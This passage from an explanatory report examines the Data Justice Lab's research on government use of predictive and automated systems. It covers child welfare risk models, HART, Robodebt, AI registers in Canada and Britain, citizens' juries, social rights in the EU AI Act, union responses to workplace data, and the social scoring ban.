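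Redden and colleagues present this as good practice, and it compares well with Michigan, where they found no record of a trial before launch. But PRECOBS was also easier to experiment with, because it scored places rather than named people, and an unnecessary patrol usually does much less harm than a false accusation of fraud. Patrols can still do harm, and campaigners in Los Angeles objected that predictions there concentrated policing on Black and Latino residents.

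### Who should have to prove what

The researchers make ten recommendations to British national and local government. They want public registers of automated systems, better-resourced regulators, more expertise in procurement, impact assessments that address systemic injustice, and a legal review of each system before it starts. They also want officials to involve the public, find out which uses people consider unacceptable, explain how they have dealt with past failures of similar systems, and adopt a "politics of care", which means taking time to consult, responding to criticism and being willing to refuse a system altogether. The tenth is to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone introducing a system must first show that it is safe and effective.

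Officials could start with the lab's Data Harm Record to learn about past failures. Two of the study's authors helped compile this collection of published accounts of harm from data systems. A council can use it to see what has gone wrong elsewhere. Since it covers only harms, it can't show how often they happen or whether a system's benefits outweigh them.

The researchers compare the burden of proof to health and safety practice, in which a supplier tests a product against standards set in advance. They also cite What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre that designed and tested predictive models for child welfare. Its researchers found no evidence that the models worked well, and they too argued that the people promoting such tools should have to prove their value. This supports the recommendation, but Redden and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so readers can't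 judge how badly the models did.

In 2014 Los Angeles County tested a model on past reports of child abuse. The false positive rate was 95%, and the county dropped the model without using it on live cases. Illinois began using a different model in 2015. Child protection staff received predictions that 369 children under the age of nine had a 100% chance of death or serious injury within two years, but the model failed to predict two deaths that became public controversies.

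However, the result of a test depends on how success is defined. The Australian government ran a pilot before it launched Robodebt, but a scheme that aims to issue more debt notices will look effective if it issues more of them. Robodebt would have failed immediately if officials had checked a sample of the debts against people's payslips. An accuracy test would not have settled the case against SyRI, which was about privacy.

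In the body of their report, the researchers also tell governments to stop using systems that automatically infer guilt. They leave this out of their final list of ten recommendations, although the Robodebt and MiDAS cases support it more directly than any of the ten. Following it would have required each government to prove a debt before collecting it, however accurate its software was.

Redden and colleagues say they don't want to discourage innovation, and that better use of data can make public services more efficient. Thomas Berlin Hovmand, a director in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, argued more strongly for prediction, telling the researchers that if officials could find and help families with vulnerable children, they might have an ethical obligation to try. His team had designed a model to find these children early, using 44 risk indicators such as a parent's unemployment or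 a missed dental appointment. In 2018, after public criticism and an unrelated data leak, the government shelved plans to allow the model.

This is a serious argument, and a high rate of false alarms doesn't necessarily defeat it. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 children will come to serious harm. A model that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the others will flag 1,070 children, more than nine-tenths of them wrongly. Reaching those 80 children may be worth it if parents are offered help they can decline, but if every flag leads to an investigation, 990 families will be investigated needlessly.

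People who make decisions without software also make mistakes. Durham police used a tool called HART to sort people in custody into high, moderate and low risk of reoffending. It was trained on about 104,000 past custody events. People it rated moderate could qualify for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme offered as an alternative to prosecution. But HART's designers had deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, and a person wrongly rated high would lose the chance to avoid prosecution through the programme.

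Officers made their own predictions alongside HART's, and the two matched only 56.2% of the time. This figure doesn't show which was right more often, and requiring proof of accuracy only for the software would leave the officers' judgement untested. Durham stopped using HART in 2020, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

There is still little evidence in favour of these tools. The best independent result among the 12 case studies is that PRECOBS was moderately effective in cities, but the police decided it wasn't worth the money. The claims made for Hackney's system lack a comparison group, and the main benefits Michigan's agency could cite were faster responses and less work for its staff.

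Governments need trials to gather better evidence, but the researchers don't always welcome them. In 2015, the New Zealand minister Anne Tolley stopped a model for predicting child abuse after several tests but before a planned observational study. Redden and colleagues praise the decision as a response to criticism. There were good reasons to stop the model, since more than half the children flagged would have been false positives and critics feared that it would punish poor families. But the cancelled study might have provided some of the proof that the researchers want from anyone proposing such a system.

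## What the lab argues for in AI regulation, and what followed

The lab's researchers want a public register of government systems, because nobody can demand proof that a system works without knowing that it exists. They have usually had to find systems by asking hundreds of public bodies or searching old news reports. The register is the simplest of their demands and the one on which governments have made the most progress.

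### Registers in Canada and Britain

Redden built a register for Canada before the government had one. She and four colleagues at the Starling Centre launched the Canadian Tracking Automated Governance (TAG) register in April 2024, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024). They partnered with Public Law Project, a British legal charity whose own list of UK government algorithms, *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023), had grown from 41 tools to 55 in its first eight months. Redden used news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

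The register had 303 entries at its launch, 95% of them (about 288) from federal agencies. Some of these tools helped predict the outcome of tax cases or sort applications for temporary visas. The Logic's *Canadian government used AI in over 300 initiatives* highlighted a public health pilot that looked for signs of suicide in "hot spots", and software the tax agency had used to gauge the tone of its internal audit reports. The list is as mixed as the lab's earlier list of 53 British councils. It shows that AI had spread across the Canadian government, but the total doesn't indicate how many of the tools affected decisions about people.

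At the time, Parliament was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government had attached to a larger bill, C-27. In *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, published in The Conversation, Redden's team objected that the Act would not apply to the government's own use of AI. They also said that ministers had rushed it and not meaningfully consulted the public. They wanted Parliament to split AIDA from the rest of the bill and redraft it. Public sector unions also wanted it to cover government departments.

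Since 2019, the government's own Directive on Automated Decision-Making had required departments to publish impact assessments, but Redden's team could find only 18, which is very few for five years. Comparing those 18 with the 303 tools exaggerates the failure, because the directive concerns administrative decisions and wouldn't cover something like the audit software.

AIDA never became law because Bill C-27 lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister's plans to resign led to the suspension of Parliament and ended the session. Political events ended a bill the critics disliked, but Canada was left with no general AI statute for either companies or government.

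The call for a register has had more success. CFJC Today's *Ottawa drafting public registry of AI projects as tech spreads through government* reported in 2025 that the federal AI strategy had promised an official one, and mentioned Redden's database as an earlier attempt to collect the information. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, launched it in late November 2025 (Werner, 2025, *Canada Launches First-Ever Public Register Tracking AI Use Across Federal Government*).

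The official register is the closest match between what the lab asked for and what a government did. Redden's database had shown that a register was feasible and had attracted national news coverage, so it may well have helped bring the official one about. But other Canadian organisations had also called for a register, and cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki already had them. The news report says that her work came before the official register, but not that it led to it.

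Redden's team had also wanted an independent public authority to run the register, whereas the Treasury Board is part of the government whose systems it records. They cited proposals for each entry to include audit results and the variables a system uses. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa similarly asked for data that researchers could download and easy access to associated records such as impact assessments. Without those details, a visa applicant could learn that software had sorted their application but not which factors had hurt their chances.

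In 2021 Britain instead introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that public bodies fill in for each tool. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by that January, fewer than the 55 tools the Public Law Project had found from outside government more than a year earlier.

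The requirement doesn't extend to councils or police forces, which ran nearly all the British systems in the lab's scoring study. A council can therefore leave its risk scores off the national list without breaking the standard. Under the UK Government's general guidance, the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, everyone working with AI in the public sector should still give the relevant parties clear, free information about a project and how it reaches decisions.

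### Democratic auditing

A register usually tells people about a system after officials have chosen it. The lab wants the public involved earlier, and in December 2018 it began a project on "democratic auditing". This had little to do with auditing in the technical sense and meant giving citizens a part in deciding how public bodies develop, introduce and manage data systems. In *Towards Democratic Auditing*, the lab said it aimed to produce a comprehensive model for this public involvement.

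*Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2022) surveyed possible approaches to participation: consultation by public institutions, citizens' juries and similar events, oversight bodies, campaign groups, alternative ways of owning and running data systems, and tools for teaching people about data. The researchers read policy documents and reports of earlier exercises, held a workshop, and interviewed officials, regulators, campaigners and makers of the teaching tools. They mainly interviewed people who organise participation, so the interviews are a better guide to how it works than to what an ordinary juror or benefit claimant thinks of it.

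They closely studied facial recognition and Risk Based Verification, the software that scores benefit claims. They found that councils had rarely consulted anyone about the scoring software and that most saw no need to. Police in South Wales and London had told the public how they were using facial recognition but had not let people's views meaningfully shape policy. Scotland had debated facial recognition more thoroughly and taken a more cautious approach, and its Biometrics Commissioner's remit appeared to include public engagement.

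The more encouraging findings concern "mini-publics", groups of people chosen, usually at random, to reflect the wider population. Members hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. A citizens' jury typically has 12 to 25 members and a citizens' assembly 50 to 250. Hintz and colleagues concluded from British examples on health data, policing and AI in the courts that people without expertise could understand the subject and produce detailed proposals, which counters the common excuse that algorithms are too technical for the public.

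It doesn't show that anyone acts on the proposals. In a later commentary, *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance*, Hintz (2025) concedes that these exercises usually fall short of giving citizens power over the decision, and that the organisers can frame the discussion so that it leads towards accepting the use of data. The 2022 report calls the result "participation-washing". Random selection is also a problem, because if a system mainly affects people on benefits, a jury that mirrors the whole population may contain only one or two of them.

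Hintz answers that juries are one method among several. He says that, together with protests, campaigns and lobbying, they change which uses of data people consider acceptable and raise the question of who gets to decide. He also wants citizens to have real control at every level, including over whether a public body introduces a particular system. His claim about changing norms is hard to test, since norms can shift for many reasons, and a department that ignored its jury could make the same claim. His argument for citizen control is more convincing, but most of the lab's examples didn't achieve it.

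*Advancing civic participation in algorithmic decision-making*, the lab's guide for officials (Warne, Dencik and Hintz, 2021), has better examples. In the Forest of Dean, 18 residents spent five days considering three possible locations for a community hospital, and the local NHS built its plans around the one they chose. In British Columbia, the government promised a referendum on whatever voting system an assembly of 160 citizens recommended. About 58% of voters backed the proposal, short of the 60% the government required.

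Neither case was about algorithms, but in both the question was narrow enough for officials to act on the answer. The drawback is that officials choose the question. The Forest of Dean jury could pick a site from a list it had not drawn up. A jury on benefit fraud software might similarly be asked to choose between two products when its members would rather have neither.

The case most closely related to AI in the Data Justice Lab guidebook is a pair of citizens' juries held in 2019. They considered whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than the ability to explain its decisions when diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors, referring offenders to rehabilitation and shortlisting job applicants. Their conclusions contributed to official advice from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped to fund the juries. Warne and his co-authors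 also suggest a permanent citizens' assembly to scrutinise automated systems in the public sector. This would address a weakness of citizens' juries, which usually disband before anyone can see whether officials followed their advice.

Governments have mostly kept participation optional. The EU's AI Act set up an advisory forum that includes civil society, but it made no definite provision for involving the public directly, as Apolitical's *Bringing the public into AI policy decision making* noted when the Act was passing into law. Campaigners were still asking for direct involvement in July 2026, when researchers and charities called for a citizens' track in the United Nations talks on AI, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* made the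 case for public involvement to the Scottish and UK governments.

The lab has also kept trying to persuade officials. Before its June 2026 conference, it released a second guidebook, *Involving the public in AI governance*, for public sector leaders. The lab introduced the book by saying that people have little say as public services turn to data and automation, much the same complaint that led to the project in 2018.

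### Social rights in the EU's AI debate

The lab's researchers also object to the usual focus of these debates. Jędrzej Niklas, who had earlier urged researchers to "decentre" technology, joined the lab and worked with Dencik on the EU's plans for AI. In *What rights matter* (2021), Niklas and Dencik argue that European policy gave most attention to privacy and discrimination and very little to social rights, such as the rights to work, health care and social security.

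Suppose a program cuts every disabled person's care by a fifth. It treats them all alike and keeps their records secure, so a privacy rule or a ban on discrimination might not help. A right to adequate care would at least give them grounds to object to the cut itself.

Niklas and Dencik looked at the public consultation on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which drew 1,215 responses. They first searched the answers to its online questionnaire for particular terms:

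| Term | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 249 |
| Privacy | 226 |
| Human rights | 217 |
| Discrimination | 196 |
| Healthcare | 129 |
| Education | 108 |
| Collective bargaining | 4 |
| Labour or workers' rights | 2 |
| Social, economic or welfare rights | 1 |
| Social security or protection | 1 |

The researchers then read submissions from 74 organisations, including companies, charities, unions and public authorities. Only 15 explicitly referred to social rights, and several of those treated social rights purely as a matter of discrimination. The share among all submissions was probably lower, because the researchers had chosen these organisations partly for their relevance to the subject.

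The Commission's questions partly explain this. Its form offered ready-made answers about fundamental rights and discrimination, had one question on workers' rights and didn't explicitly mention social rights. Niklas and Dencik acknowledge this and treat it as part of the problem. The counts for health care and education also show that people cared about these services, even if they didn't describe them as rights. So the study is good evidence about the language of the debate, but it can't show that respondents were indifferent to welfare.

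Social rights are harder to address in an AI law. They usually cost money, and courts find them more difficult to enforce than a right to be left alone. A technology regulation is also an odd place to settle how much care a disabled person should get. Niklas and Dencik don't propose a clause that would settle this, and they accept that redistribution may require changes to institutions and the economy that are hard to express as rights.

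The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, along with many of those used in hiring and managing workers. A group representing French social security institutions had asked in the consultation for all of social security to count as high-risk, so the idea had other backers. High-risk systems must meet requirements, including those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Niklas and Dencik had thought procedural safeguards of this kind insufficient, and the program that cut everyone's care could meet them.

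Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, made a similar argument to a larger audience. He visited Britain in 2018 and reported to the UN General Assembly in 2019 on what he called the "digital welfare state". He warned that governments were using data to detect and punish claimants, often while cutting budgets, and that they escaped scrutiny by presenting the change as merely technical. He also submitted a brief to the Dutch court that later ruled against SyRI. Niklas and Dencik rely on his report, which is evidence that he influenced the lab but leaves open whether the lab influenced him.

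### Unions and data at work

Dencik thinks trade unions are best placed to bring social rights into the debate. In *Towards Data Justice Unionism* (2021), she complained that workers had had hardly any input into plans for governing AI. That year she, Jessica Brand and Sarah Murphy interviewed officials from 15 British unions, including unions for postal workers, train drivers, shop staff and academics.

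One of the officials' main complaints was that employers introduced technology for one purpose and then used it for another. For *The Datafied Workplace and Trade Unions in the UK*, Brand, Dencik and Murphy (2023) heard that managers had used van security cameras to track staff, and that cameras had ended up recording how long people took for lunch. Consultation was often poor. A Unison official said "we're not always listened to but we're always consulted", while the bakers' union said companies tended to put cameras up "when nobody's about".

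Many unions wanted new data rights, such as a right to know what an employer has collected. In their later article, *What do data rights do for workers* (2024), Dencik, Brand and Murphy argue that such rights mean little unless workers also have power in the workplace. Data protection law gives rights to individuals and often relies on consent, but someone who fears losing their job can't freely refuse. The authors add that campaigning for data rights may distract unions from organising and even make oppressive technology look legitimate.

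They prefer collective agreements, and unions have won some. The postal workers' union accepted a system for scanning in and out of work on condition that Royal Mail did not link the data to pay. Unite, a general union, secured an agreement for trained technology representatives, who monitor new systems much as safety representatives monitor hazards.

The officials disagreed about how far this could go. The same postal union wanted legislation, because its agreements weren't legally binding and a company could abandon them. An official at Prospect pointed out that many workplaces, especially private ones, have no collective bargaining. For a warehouse worker without a recognised union, an individual right to see their data may be the only tool available. The authors are right that it is a poor substitute for bargaining, but that isn't a reason to do without it. They also left out platform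 work such as Uber driving, where unions have used data protection law in court to demand drivers' records.

EU law has since moved some way towards the unions' position. Under the AI Act, employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but neither group can veto its use. A separate directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives about automated monitoring and decisions. Neither law applies to employers' practices within Britain, where the interviews took place. The lab has a direct connection to the Welsh Parliament through Murphy, who is a member, but this alone does not show that the research changed a law.

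### The EU's social scoring ban and British law

The AI Act bans "social scoring", a much narrower category than the lab's "citizen scoring". The ban has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

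The Act doesn't bind a British council scoring its own residents. If Bristol were in the EU, its exploitation model would be a difficult case. It drew on school, police and housing records, so much of the data came from other settings. But the council intended the score to get a child help, and a court would have to decide whether unwanted attention from social workers counted as bad treatment. The European Commission's guidance on the ban gives an example of a system that would be banned. It profiles families using the parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in various settings, and officials then remove children over lapses as small as a missed doctor's appointment.

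If Risk Based Verification scored benefit claims using information relevant to those claims, it would probably fall outside the ban, though it might count as high-risk. Another part of the Act bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Avon and Somerset's offender scores would probably fall outside that ban too, because they are based on recorded offences and officers make the final decision. The data-matching in Camden and the health planning in Kent are even further from what the Act prohibits.

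The ban fits the lab's concerns, but that is weak evidence that the lab influenced it. The EU's own expert group had recommended outlawing mass scoring in 2019, and the public argument was often about China's social credit system.

Britain's law on automated decisions has become more permissive. The rule inherited from the EU let an organisation make a significant decision about someone entirely by computer only if a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

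These safeguards would have helped someone facing a Robodebt-style bill, if the human who intervened checked the calculation. They do much less for people with a score in Bristol or Avon and Somerset, where officials say a professional always decides. The law treats a decision as fully automated only if no human had a meaningful part in it. A family could argue that a social worker had simply followed the score, but they would first have to find out that the score existed.
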